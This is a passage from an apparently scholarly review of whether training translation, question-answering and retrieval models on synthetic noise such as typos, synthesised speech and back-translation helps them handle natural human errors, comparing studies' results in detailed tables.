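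However, deletion accounts for 17% of the German errors, and training on deletion alone recovered 23% of the lost BLEU points, so it probably helped with some other errors too. This is weak evidence, because BLEU does not fall in strict proportion to the number of misspelt words. A direct test would score misspellings that a single edit can produce separately from the others, but Karpukhin and colleagues do not report one.

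### What differs between the two translation studies

The two studies share the talks, the target language and the general type of word encoder. They differ in at least seven other respects:

| | Belinkov and Bisk | Karpukhin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Swap, shuffle, neighbouring key | Deletion, insertion, random substitution, swap |
| Words altered in training | All, or all of four letters and more | About 40% |
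| Words left clean | None, or only short ones | About 60% |
| Mixing of operations | One kind per sentence | A new draw for each word |
| Repetition | One fixed noisy copy | New noise at every pass |
| Network behind the character CNN | LSTM | Transformer |
| Test words with human errors (French, German, Czech) | 41%, 40%, 51% | 54%, 39%, 25% |

An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word while keeping a running memory. The last row means that the French and Czech tests differ in difficulty between the two studies, while the German tests are almost equally hard.

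The ablation is most informative about the operations. The models trained on swaps alone and substitutions alone had everything else that was new in 2019, namely a Transformer architecture, fresh noise at every pass and 90% clean words. Their scores on German human errors still changed by only +1.55 and −0.50, within the range of the fifteen synthetic results from 2018. So these three changes together were not enough to produce a large gain when the noise consisted of small amounts of the old operations.

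The ablation says much less about the amount of noise, because it varies together with the number of operations. Suppose that words stayed clean when an operation was left out of the mixture, which the paper does not spell out. The runs then lie on a diagonal:

| Words altered | One operation | Three operations | Four operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.99 to 17.39 | not run | not run |
| 30% | not run | 14.96 to 23.07 | not run |
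| 40% | not run | not run | 23.34 |

The full mixture has three more operations than deletion alone and four times as much noise, and either difference could account for its score being six points higher (23.34 against 17.39). Two further runs would help to separate them, one with deletion applied to 40% of the words and one with all four operations at 2.5% each.

An experiment on a different task suggests that the amount of noise matters. Náplava and colleagues trained a system that labels words with their grammatical properties and analyses sentence structure. They kept the mixture of errors the same and varied only the amount of noise in the training data. For all four groups of Czech writers, the system did best when the training text was about as noisy as the test text. If translation works the same way, the single-operation models were trained with too little noise for a test with 39%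 misspelt words, the full mixture had about the right amount, and Belinkov and Bisk's training text, with nearly every word altered, had far too much.

The type of network probably explains little of the initial vulnerability. When trained on clean text, the Transformer lost about 22 points on German text with human errors, and Belinkov and Bisk's LSTM lost about 21. A Transformer may still learn more from the same noise.

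### Deletions and insertions in the older network

Training the 2018 model on deletions and insertions would separate the effect of the noise operations from the effect of the network. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, had done almost exactly this before the 2019 study appeared, using the same talks, the same kind of LSTM with a character CNN, and Belinkov and Bisk's program for inserting human errors.

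Their tests with the older types of noise largely confirm the 2018 result. Training on keyboard typos or shuffled words made the model worse on human errors in five of six cases and improved its score by 0.66 points in the sixth. Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained a model on random substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps. Its score on human errors rose from 19.17 to 21.59 in French, from 17.24 to 20.22 in German and from 13.55 to 14.15 in Czech. The model lost between 3 and 4 points on clean text.

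Adding missing and extra letters to the training noise does help the older network, but only by 0.6 to 3 points. Even these gains may be slightly inflated, because Ebrahimi and colleagues set the proportions of the four operations according to how often each occurs among the human errors, which gave them some information about the test. Karpukhin and colleagues used equal proportions.

Another model in the study did better. The program used the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible edit would increase the error, and picked the most harmful edit for every word. It generated new examples at every pass, and training also included the clean text. Scores on human errors rose by 4.48 points in French and German and by 2.02 in Czech, and the model lost less than one point on clean text.

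The share of the loss recovered makes the studies easier to compare:

| Training noise | Network | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles and keyboard typos (Belinkov and Bisk) | LSTM | 5% | 8% | −9% |
| Random edits, including deletions and insertions (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | LSTM | 13% | 20% | 5% |
| Most harmful edits, redrawn, plus clean text (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | LSTM | 24% | 31% | 16% |
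| Random edits to 40% of words, redrawn (Karpukhin and colleagues) | Transformer | 28% | 50% | 21% |

The order is the same in all three languages. In French and Czech, the better of the two LSTMs trained on deletions and insertions comes close to the Transformer, which suggests that the training set-up matters more than the network. In German, a large gap remains. But the third row differs from the second in three ways (harmful edits, fresh noise and clean text), so the table doesn't show which of them helped with human errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues do report that they needed the clean text to score well on clean input.

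### Later translation experiments

No later study repeats the 2019 ablation with the amount of noise held constant. Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020), in *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, used the most similar model. They objected that the 2019 results rest on small datasets, and trained Transformers on 4.5 million sentence pairs, about twenty times as many as the TED talks provide. But they took their training and test noise from the same lists of human errors, so their gains don't show whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural noise.

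The study's results help with two of the other differences, model architecture and the amount of training data. Putting a character CNN in front of a Transformer did not protect it from misspellings. When trained on clean text and tested with 30% of the German words misspelt, that model fell from 27.08 to 11.59 BLEU, and an ordinary subword Transformer fell from 28.04 to 11.48. Training on more data did not prevent the drop either.

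The second result is that training on noise did not worsen translation of clean text. Passban and colleagues continued training the subword model on text in which half of the sentences contained a single misspelt word. Its score with 30% misspelt words rose to 27.51, and its score on clean German rose slightly, to 28.46. In the 2018 study, training on human errors had lowered the German model's score on clean text by 9 points. The results probably differ because Belinkov and Bisk misspelt every word they could, although the larger dataset and starting from a model trained on clean text may also have helped.

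*Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports gains on social media text from training on noise designed to resemble it, whereas Karpukhin and colleagues' recipe made almost no difference on Reddit posts. The social media noise includes inserted and deleted letters, random emoticons, common function words and profanity, and Karpukhin and colleagues point out that nobody measured the effect of the spelling noise separately. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) cite *Improving Robustness* and Belinkov and Bisk's paper as contradictory, and call it an open question whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural errors.

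The most direct evidence from translation uses sentences that still contain their writers' own mistakes. Náplava and colleagues collected 2,223 Czech sentences from users of the website reverso.net, along with corrected versions and English translations. They trained one Transformer on clean text and another on a mixture of clean and noisy text. Their program creates the noise by changing letters, accents, capitals, word endings, punctuation, spacing and word order, at rates estimated from hand-corrected texts from sources other than the website.

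Noise training raised the score on the users' original sentences from 43.3 to 47.0, while the score on the corrected versions fell slightly, from 50.9 to 50.5. The noise-trained model recovered about half of the points lost to users' mistakes, compared with a fifth for Czech in the 2019 study. Correcting the sentences automatically before translation raised the score only to 44.1. Náplava and colleagues did not train a translation model on plain random letter edits for comparison, so the larger recovery could come from the realistic error rates, the wider range of errors or the much larger training set.

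## The case from question answering: typed, spoken and translated questions

The translation studies of 2018 and 2019 relied mainly on human misspellings that a program had placed in clean text. For question answering, Ravichander and colleagues had people type and speak the test questions. For each of three ways a question can reach a computer (typing, speech and machine translation), they built one test set by program and one from human input. They then added synthetic noise to BERT's training questions and measured how its answers to the human versions changed.

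### Three pairs of test sets

All the test sets start from the same 1,190 SQuAD questions, which professional translators had already put into ten languages. The passages stay clean.

The synthetic typing set contains questions with neighbouring-key errors, and the natural set contains questions that three people retyped. The typists made few mistakes, and almost half of their questions match the originals exactly.

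For speech, a synthesiser read the questions aloud for the synthetic set, and three people read them aloud for the natural set. Google's speech recogniser then transcribed both sets of recordings.

For the synthetic translation set, a program translated the English questions into German and back. The natural set started with professional translations of the questions, which Google Translate turned back into English. In the natural sets for both speech and translation, people supplied the input, but machines made most of the errors.

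The word error rate in the table is the number of replaced, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the original. The F1 scores are for BERT trained on clean questions, and the natural translation score is for German.

| Input | Version | Word error rate | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | | 0% | 84.66 |
| Speech | Synthetic | 16.6% | 77.02 |
| | Natural | 30.7% | 67.13 |
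| Translation | Synthetic | 29.4% | 79.08 |
| | Natural | 43.3% | 79.98 |
| Keyboard | Synthetic | 23.9% | 73.64 |
| | Natural | 7.4% | 81.84 |

BERT did much worse on human speech than on synthesised speech, but much better on natural typos than on synthetic ones. Ravichander and colleagues point out that they could set the synthetic typo rate as high as they liked, whereas a synthesiser always speaks clearly. BERT lost only 2.8 points to natural typos, so noise training could not recover much.

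### What noise training recovered

Ravichander and colleagues report that augmentation raised BERT's F1 from 67.13 to 75.89 on human speech, from 79.98 to 80.83 on translated questions and from 81.84 to 82.43 on retyped questions. The score on clean questions fell from 84.66 to 83.89. These look like the results of a single model, but an appendix shows that they are the best scores of three models, each trained with a different noise. These are the full results on the natural test sets:

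| Noise added in training | Clean | Speech | Translation | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.66 | 67.13 | 79.98 | 81.84 |
| Typos | 83.89 | 66.04 | 80.20 | 82.22 |
| Synthesised speech | 83.41 | 75.89 | 80.32 | 82.43 |
| Back-translation | 83.17 | 68.11 | 80.83 | 81.05 |
| All three | 80.64 | 74.61 | 80.25 | 78.55 |

Training on synthesised speech recovered half of the points that the model trained on clean data had lost on human speech, while training on back-translation recovered 18% of the loss from translation errors.

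In the most direct test of whether synthetic typos prepare a model for human ones, training raised the score on human typos by only 0.38 points, or 13% of the points lost to those typos. On synthetic typos, the same model gained 4.4 points, or 43% of the points lost. The gain on human typos suggests that some of the training carried over, but it is small enough to be chance.

Training on one kind of noise did little to help with the others. Training on typos made BERT slightly worse on human speech, and training on back-translation made it slightly worse on human typing. The model trained on all three kinds lost 4 points on clean questions and did worse on retyped questions than the model with no noise training. In machine translation, Karpukhin and colleagues found that training on a mixture of four kinds of letter edit worked better than training on any one of them alone, but speech, translation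 and typing errors have much less in common than those edits do.

Noise training cannot correct for translation errors that change the question. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 questions translated from Hindi that BERT got wrong although it could answer the English originals. Of these, 31% had become a different type of question, and 10% had swapped roles. For example, a question about which market the Grainger Market replaced became one about which market replaced it. In such cases the original answer is no longer correct. Back-translated training questions may contain the same errors, and a model trained on them learns to give wrong answers to the questions as worded.

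### Why speech noise helped with typos

The best score on retyped questions came from training on speech noise, not typos. Ravichander and colleagues note this but do not explain it.

The difference may be chance. Counting only exact matches, the model trained on speech noise answered 842 of the 1,190 retyped questions correctly, the model trained on typos 836, and the model trained on clean data 823. The six-question lead over the typo-trained model could easily disappear in a second training run.

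If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is that the speech noise also contained misspellings. Ravichander and colleagues produced the training data with ESPnet, an open-source recogniser, rather than Google's. ESPnet builds words from fragments, so it can output words that do not exist. It transcribed one recording about the Panthers' defence players as "how many pantols the tent places were slected for the probol". People also leave out letters, as in *slected*, but the program for synthetic typos only replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard.

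People rarely make that particular mistake. Ravichander and colleagues went through 150 questions from the website Yahoo! Answers and found 31 errors that they put down to typing rather than to the writer's spelling:

| Typing error | Number |
|---|---|
| Missing letter | 10 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 9 |
| Extra letter | 5 |
| Misplaced space | 4 |
| Other wrong letter | 2 |
| Letter from a neighbouring key | 1 |

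Their main typo program therefore produced the rarest error in the sample. This fits the 2019 ablation, in which deletions helped most and substitutions alone did not help. They also collected 1,742 human misspellings from Wikipedia, but do not say whether these went into the training data. A program that also dropped and swapped letters might have done better, so the 0.38-point gain is weak evidence against synthetic typos in general.

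### Missing question marks

Speech recognisers usually leave out punctuation, and part of the gain on speech comes from the model learning to handle questions without it. BERT was trained on questions that end in a question mark, and removing only the punctuation from clean questions lowered its score by about 5 points.

Two experiments show roughly how much punctuation matters. On clean questions without punctuation, the model trained on speech noise scored 82.7 and the clean-trained model 79.2, a difference of 3.5 points. When Ravichander and colleagues added a question mark to the recogniser's output, the clean-trained model gained 6.52 points on human speech, compared with the 8.76 points gained from noise training. Punctuation may therefore account for between two fifths and three quarters of the gain from noise training. Adding question marks for the noise-trained model as well would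 show how much of the gain remains, but the paper does not report this test.

The noise-trained model did learn to cope better with missing words. When Ravichander and colleagues deleted all the function words (such as articles and pronouns) from the clean questions, it scored 76.1 and the clean-trained model scored 67.8. With all nouns and adjectives deleted instead, the scores were 68.6 and 66.0. Both models still did well without the nouns, which suggests that they can often guess the answer from the passage and the remaining words, and that this task is therefore rather forgiving of noise.

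The results on synthesised speech also suggest that punctuation is only part of the explanation. Those transcripts lack question marks too, but training on speech noise raised the score on them by only 1.3 points, compared with 8.8 on human speech. The figure of 1.3 may be a misprint, because the same pair of scores appears in the neighbouring column for translation. But the model trained on all three noises shows a similar pattern, gaining 2.8 and 7.5 points. One possible reason is the heavy noise in the training data. ESPnet got 57% of the words wrong on the synthesised test recordings, compared with 17% for Google's recogniser. The model may therefore have learned to cope with badly garbled questions, which are more common among the human recordings.

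Scores also varied widely between speakers, which the average does not show. Four people recorded the same 100 questions, and the clean-trained BERT scored 67.3, 65.6, 59.8 and 33.0 on their recordings. Ravichander and colleagues did not control the recording conditions or report which speakers benefited from noise training.

### Repairing the question instead

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to correct the questions before BERT read them. Their own method treats a word as suspicious if it occurs in the question but not in the passage, and replaces it with the most similarly spelt word from the passage, provided that one is close enough. They applied this either to names only or to all nouns and adjectives. The table gives the change in F1 compared with clean training and no repair:

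| Remedy | Speech | Translation | Keyboard | Clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair names | +0.21 | +0.07 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Repair nouns and adjectives | −0.12 | −0.22 | +0.76 | +0.11 |
| Add a question mark | +6.52 | | | |
| Spellchecker | | | +1.41 | |
| Train on the matching noise | +8.76 | +0.85 | +0.38 | −0.77 to −1.49 |

For human typing, an ordinary spellchecker worked better than any kind of noise training and recovered half of the loss. For speech, noise training was the best remedy, but its lead over the other remedies was much smaller than its gain over no remedy. Repairing questions from the passage also requires having the right passage, which a search engine would still have to find.

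### Spoken trivia questions

Peskov, Barrow and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Noisy Inputs for Question Answering*, had earlier trained models on synthesised speech and tested them on human speech. A synthesiser read 96,000 questions from Quizbowl, a trivia competition whose questions are several sentences long, and a speech recogniser transcribed them, getting about half the words wrong. Their main model averages the vectors of the words in a question and picks an answer from a fixed list. They compared it with a search method that looks for earlier questions with the same words.

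The human test consists of five questions, each read by ten people. The model answered 44% of these 50 recordings correctly and the search method 56%. Both had answered all five questions correctly when trained and tested on clean text. On a recorded episode of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the model answered 1.7% of the clues correctly, or one of about sixty.

Peskov and colleagues then gave the model more information about the recogniser's uncertainty. In one version, the recogniser had to output its best guess instead of marking a word as unknown. In another, the model gave less weight to words that the recogniser had transcribed with low confidence. The second change raised accuracy from 33.5% to 37.4% on synthesised questions. On the human recordings, it raised accuracy from 44% to 46%, which is one more correct answer out of 50.

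In this experiment, a model trained on synthesised speech answered some questions spoken by people. The experiment does not show that the noise in the training data helped, because Peskov and colleagues never tested the spoken questions on a model trained on clean data.

### Finding passages for spoken questions

Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022) made the missing comparison in a larger experiment, reported in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*. They studied an earlier step in question answering, finding the passages that might contain the answer. They used a dense retriever, which turns the question and each passage into vectors and ranks the passages by the inner product of their vectors with the question's.

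They trained three versions of this retriever on questions from Google's search logs, one on clean text, one with added typos and one with added transcripts of synthesised American speech. The typo program makes random letter edits and keyboard errors and inserts common human misspellings from a dictionary. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas describe it in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022).

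For the natural test, four people from France, Greece, India and Russia read out 700 questions between them. The recogniser got 40% of their words wrong, about twice its error rate for the synthesised American voice. The scores are the percentages of questions for which the answer appeared in the first five passages:

| Noise added in training | Synthesised speech | Human speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.88 | 16.64 |
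| Typos | 46.91 | 24.82 |
| Synthesised speech | 55.38 | 29.98 |

Sidiropoulos and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic noise does not generalise well to natural speech. This fairly describes the scores, since even the best retriever found the answer for only 30% of the spoken questions, whereas the clean-trained one scored 66% on the full set of written questions. It does not describe the improvement, however. Training on synthesised speech raised the score by 16.5 points on synthesised speech and 13.3 on human speech, so most of the gain carried over. Training on typos raised both scores by about 8 points. Belinkov and Bisk's conclusion about their translation models could also refer to either the scores or the improvement, but their gains were close to zero.

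The experiment also can't separate the effect of human speech from the effect of accent, because the speakers had accents that were absent from the training data. Accent matters even for synthesised voices. The retriever trained on American speech scored 54.8 on the American voice, 53.5 on an Australian one and 46.4 on an Indian one. Recordings of Americans reading the same questions would distinguish the two effects.

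The retriever's score on synthesised speech rose steadily as training included more questions with synthetic noise, from 41.9 with none to 44.3 with 400, 48.7 with 4,000 and 54.8 with 40,000. Sidiropoulos and colleagues do not report the same series for human speech.

Real recordings can also serve as training data. For *HeySQuAD*, Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues (2023) collected 76,000 questions spoken by people. They report that adding transcripts of such questions to the training data improved answers to spoken questions by 12.51%. But recording people on this scale is expensive, and researchers still rely on synthesised speech. *VoxMind* (2026) reports that a spoken assistant trained on synthesised speech scored about 7 points lower on 150 human recordings than on synthesised versions of the same requests (86.0 against 93.3 on one measure and 60.7 against 67.3 on another). In 60 of the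 recordings, the speakers deliberately stuttered or hesitated, or spoke against background noise, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary speech.

### Misspelt search queries

Search engines receive many queries with typos, and because queries are short, a retriever has few other words to rely on. Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, trained a dense retriever on half a million Bing queries. Each time a query came up in training, their program had a one-half probability of adding a single typo. The typo could be an inserted letter, a deleted letter, a letter replaced at random, two adjacent letters swapped, or a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key.

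Zhuang and Zuccon measured the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and nothing if it is not in the first ten. Training on synthetic typos raised the average on queries with such typos from 0.141 to 0.219, while the average on clean queries stayed about the same (0.296 and 0.300). Real typos were rare in the data, and the one example they give is the query *sydeny climate*. The retriever trained on clean queries did not rank the right passage in its first thousand results, and the one trained on typos ranked it 127th, which is still too low to help the person searching.

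A year later, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, added 60 misspelt queries that people had typed into the search engine AOL, along with corrected versions. For these and for two of the synthetic tests, they used nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top. The first row gives the mean reciprocal rank. All rows are for the same BERT retriever, with and without noise training:

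| Test queries | Clean | Typos, clean training | Typos, noise training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, synthetic typos | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.215 | 42% |
| TREC 2019, synthetic typos | 0.608 | 0.298 | 0.434 | 44% |
| TREC 2020, synthetic typos | 0.633 | 0.323 | 0.466 | 46% |
| AOL, real typos | 0.722 | 0.283 | 0.408 | 28% |

Training on synthetic typos clearly helped with real ones, and the gain was statistically significant even with only 60 queries. But the retriever recovered a smaller share of the performance lost to typos than it did on synthetic ones. The test also favours the method, because Zhuang and Zuccon chose only queries whose errors were of types their program produces. It doesn't measure how well the method handles phonetic misspellings that take more than one edit.

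They then changed both the model and the training. CharacterBERT replaces BERT's subwords with a character CNN, so that a misspelt word remains a single unit. On its own, this hardly helped with real typos (0.297 against 0.283). In the new training method, self-teaching, the model has to rank passages for the misspelt query *q′* as it ranks them for the clean query *q*:

$$L = L_{\text{rank}}(q) + \sum_{p} s_{q'}(p)\,\log\frac{s_{q'}(p)}{s_q(p)}$$

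The first term trains the model to rank passages correctly for the clean query. In the second, *s* is the share of the total score that the model gives to passage *p*, and the sum is zero when the two rankings agree. The second term adjusts only the scores for the misspelt query, so the model can't reduce it by getting worse on clean queries. CharacterBERT with self-teaching scored 0.473 on the real typos and recovered 42% of the performance lost to them, compared with 62 to 72% on synthetic typos. The better method therefore did not close the gap between synthetic and real typos.

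Zhuang and Zuccon mixed clean and misspelt AOL queries in different proportions. They found that this version did better than the plain BERT retriever once 8% of the queries had typos, and that the difference became statistically significant at about 30%.

Correcting the spelling was at least as effective as noise training, as it was with the retyped questions. A simple rule-based checker in front of the clean-trained BERT retriever scored 0.475 on the real typos, about the same as CharacterBERT with self-teaching. But it also changed words that were already correct, and lowered the score on clean Bing queries from 0.325 to 0.276. Microsoft's commercial checker, which draws on large amounts of search data, scored 0.716 on the real typos and recovered nearly all of the loss without harming clean queries. Noise training remains useful where no such checker is available or a second system would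 be too slow or costly. *QE-RAG* (2025) reports that both approaches also help when a language model answers from the documents a retriever finds, though its query errors are simulated.

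## The case from question answering: passages changed by Wikipedia editors

Wu and colleagues replaced the passages with versions that Wikipedia editors had revised, whereas Ravichander and colleagues changed the questions. Wu and colleagues report that training on synthetic noise helped their models cope with these edits, and they point out that Belinkov and Bisk had found otherwise in translation. But they tested this on questions chosen because models had got them wrong, and a model can improve on such questions without having learned anything from the noise.

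### From revision history to test passage

SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so earlier and later versions of them exist. Wu and colleagues collected the full revision history of each article in SQuAD's development set and compared every revision with the one before. They kept the paragraphs that an editor had changed if both versions were longer than 500 characters. When the older version matched a SQuAD passage, they replaced the passage with the newer version. If a passage had several possible replacements, they picked one at random.

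The questions and the correct answers stay the same. An edited passage qualified only if, for at least one of its questions, all the recorded answers still occurred in the text. This check compares strings, so it doesn't show whether the passage still supports the answer.

One passage lists business people who studied at the University of Chicago, and the question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO is among them. The answer is Jon Corzine. An editor later added nine names, including Jon Winkelreid, "CEO of TPG Group and former COO of Goldman Sachs". GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B answered "Jon Corzine" when given the old list and "Jon Winkelreid" when given the new one. Corzine's entry had not changed, but the new entry had "CEO" and "Goldman Sachs" next to another name.

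### What the editors changed

Wu and colleagues sorted the edits by purpose. Copy-editing (better wording, grammar or spelling) and elaboration (new content) were the most common. The other categories include clarifications, fact updates such as new dates and figures, reordered text, simplifications and vandalism. Many of these edits improve the passage, so it is unclear whether they count as noise.

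Edits were more likely to cause errors when they changed the sentence containing the answer. Among answerable questions, that sentence was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed right, but in only 34.5% of the cases where at least one model went from a right answer to a wrong one. The purpose of an edit did not predict whether it would cause an error. The mix of purposes was similar in 210 passages where a model failed and 210 where every model stayed right. The number of bytes changed made little or no difference either. Copy-editing was involved in more than 40% of the failures, probably because it changed the answer sentence more often than other edits did.

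In a further 85 passages, at least two models answered wrongly on the original but correctly on the edited version. Vandalism had both good and bad effects on answers. In a passage about Jacksonville's urban sprawl after the Second World War, a vandal changed the number of the war. The question asks what the city suffered from after the First World War, which the original passage does not say. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, correctly treated the question as unanswerable with the original passage but answered "rapid urban sprawl" after the vandalism.

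To check that the questions could still be answered after the edits, two people answered the questions for the 210 passages on which a model had failed, and a third settled their disagreements. They found the correct answer in 86% of cases. They saw only the edited passages, so the other 14% could be questions that the edits had made unanswerable or human mistakes.

### A small loss on all passages and a large one on selected passages

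Wu and colleagues tested sixteen pre-trained encoders, all BERT or its relatives, on two versions of SQuAD. SQuAD 1.1 contains only answerable questions, and SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that cannot be answered from the passage. On the full sets of edited passages, the encoders lost between 0.2% and 1.5% of their F1 score. The largest loss they report, 3.06%, is for one model on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

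Many answers can change even when the net loss is this small, because gains and losses partly cancel out. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) similarly reports that adding irrelevant text to a language model's prompt hardly changes overall accuracy but changes the answers to individual questions.

To study the failures more closely, Wu and colleagues built two challenge sets with a search program. For each pair of neighbouring revisions, the program first treated the older version as the original and the newer one as the replacement. It counted how often, across all sixteen encoders and all questions, a model answered exactly right on the original but scored below 40 F1 on the replacement. Then it swapped the two versions and counted again. It kept the direction with more failures and removed every question that no model had failed.

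Suppose a passage has three questions, and sixteen encoders are tested on them. Going from the old version of the passage to the new, five encoders fail the first question, none fails the second and one fails the third. Going from new to old, two encoders fail the second question. The program chooses old to new because it has six failures against two, and it keeps the first and third questions because at least one encoder fails each of them in that direction.

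Finally, they kept only pairs whose original was a SQuAD passage. If a passage still had several replacements, they took the one with the most remaining questions. The first challenge set has 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1, and the second has 442 from SQuAD 2.0, 226 of them unanswerable.

The table shows the change in each model's score as a percentage of its score on the original passages. The encoders and Flan-T5 are scored by F1. The other language models get a point for each response that contains a correct answer.

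| Model | SQuAD 1.1, all edits | First challenge set | SQuAD 2.0, all edits | Second challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.6% | −32.4% | −0.7% | −26.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.3% | −11.9% | −1.5% | −18.7% |
| DeBERTa-large | −0.5% | −15.2% | −1.1% | −15.8% |
| Flan-T5-xl | −1.0% | −11.1% | −1.4% | −12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4% | −13.2% | −1.3% | −6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% | +0.4% | −9.6% |
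| Falcon 7B | −0.9% | −6.4% | −5.4% | −28.3% |
| GPT-4o | | −7.8% | | −6.2% |

GPT-4o's score fell from 93.16 to 85.9 on the first set (from 218 correct answers to 201) and from 80.09 to 75.11 on the second. Falcon's score fell by about nine points, from 32.8 to 23.5. That is a relative loss of 28%, which is large because Falcon's starting score was low.

The search did not use the language models, so their losses are good evidence that certain edits make questions harder for many kinds of model. The losses are a poor guide to the effect of a typical edit, however, since Llama 3.1 8B lost 15.6% on the first challenge set but only 0.4% on the full set of edited SQuAD 1.1 passages.

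Edits lowered scores more on seven other benchmarks, for which Wu and colleagues did not use the search. The average loss across thirteen language models ranged from 3.9% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, to 22.2% on DROP, whose questions require counting, arithmetic or comparison. The loss on DROP may be partly an artefact of outdated answers. If a question asks for the difference between two figures and an editor updates one of them, the recorded answer becomes wrong, even if that answer still appears as a number elsewhere in the passage.

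### Retraining on other people's edits

Wu and colleagues then tried to make six of the encoders more robust. They first added naturally edited passages to the original training data, taking the edits from the revision histories of the 392 articles in SQuAD's training set. Each version of SQuAD gained about 5,300 passages, with 22,033 questions for SQuAD 1.1 and 32,993 for SQuAD 2.0. The training and test edits came from different articles, so the models could not memorise the test edits the way Belinkov and Bisk's models could memorise misspellings.

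These are the F1 scores before and after retraining:

| Model | First set, original | First set, edited | Second set, original | Second set, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 | 59.1 → 55.4 | 43.3 → 45.5 |
| BERT-large | 83.7 → 80.1 | 70.2 → 67.5 | 68.4 → 69.3 | 55.0 → 59.5 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.2 → 86.6 | 74.8 → 76.1 | 80.7 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 67.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 | 84.3 → 82.7 | 68.5 → 71.8 |
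| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.6 → 90.9 | 78.8 → 81.1 | 86.1 → 84.1 | 69.6 → 72.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 | 86.7 → 85.1 | 73.0 → 74.5 |

Scores on edited passages rose in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large each lost almost three points on the first set. RoBERTa-large also did not become more robust on that set by the study's own measure, relative loss, which grew slightly from 11.9% to 12.2%.

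The results for the first set are weaker than they appear in the table. Out of 1,404 answers on the edited passages, the six models together had 922 exact matches before retraining and 928 afterwards. DistilBERT gained six, and the gains and losses of the other five models cancelled out. On the second set, all six models improved, and the total rose from 1,603 to 1,687 out of 2,652.

### Retraining on synthetic noise

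The experiment that bears most directly on the dispute used synthetic noise instead of human edits. Wu and colleagues corrupted the training passages with thirteen programs, each with a noise rate of 30%:

| Level | Programs |
|---|---|
| Letters | Imitate scanning errors; insert letters; substitute letters; swap letters inside a word; swap letters anywhere |
| Words | Delete single words; delete a run of words; swap neighbouring words; split a word in two; replace words with synonyms; replace words with ones that a language model suggests; insert words (two methods) |

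They retrained DeBERTa-large with each kind of noise separately and tested it on both challenge sets. They then retrained the other five encoders the same way and tested them on the first set.

They report that training on synthetic noise generally helped models handle the human edits, and in some cases helped more than training on human edits did. The benefit was greatest for DistilBERT, the weakest model, and shrank in larger and more complex ones. As with training on human edits, training on synthetic noise could lower scores on the original passages.

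If the gains are real, the transfer is striking, because the programs damage letters or shuffle, drop and replace words, whereas the editors rewrite sentences and add facts. Only the synonym and word-replacement programs come close to copy-editing, and none of the programs does anything like adding nine more alumni. The synthetic and natural changes overlap much less here than random letter edits and human misspellings do, so to produce these gains the synthetic noise would have to act as a general regulariser.

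But gains from such different kinds of noise would also be unsurprising if something other than the noise mostly caused them. The cases where synthetic noise did better than human edits are also weak evidence, because each model had thirteen attempts with synthetic noise and only one with natural edits. The best of thirteen results will often beat a single result by luck.

### Questions chosen because a model failed

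Fine-tuning is partly random because the part of the network that picks out the answer starts from random weights, and the training examples come in random order. Two runs on the same data will therefore disagree on some questions. If we collect the questions that one run got wrong, some will be hard and others will be ones it missed by chance. A second run will get some of those chance misses right, so the score on this collection will rise because of regression to the mean, even if the training is no better.

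Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, measured how large the effect can be. They asked crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages that a particular model would get wrong, and kept only the questions that had defeated it. They then trained the same model on the same data ten more times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 10,000 questions of the defeating kind. These are the F1 scores on new questions that had defeated the original run:

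| Model | Original run | New runs on the same data | Trained on questions that defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 5.5 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| BERT | 5.3 | 29.4 | 47.9 |
| RoBERTa | 5.9 | 26.7 | 41.0 |

The original runs got none of the questions exactly right, while the new runs of BERT got 19%. Without the middle column, training on questions that had defeated a model would seem to have raised BERT's score by 43 points, but 24 of those points came from rerunning the old training. BiDAF, an older LSTM-based model, would seem to have gained six points, but it scored ten points lower than when Bartolo and colleagues retrained it on SQuAD.

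The effect must be smaller in the challenge sets, because sixteen encoders took part in selecting the questions. A question that several encoders failed would have entered the test whatever any one of them did, so its selection does not bias that one model's score. The problem lies with questions that only one model failed. These are in the test only because that model got them wrong. Ignoring the choice of direction, which adds to the bias, the gain we should expect for model *j* from a rerun without any noise is

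$$\text{expected gain}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S_j} p_{ij}$$

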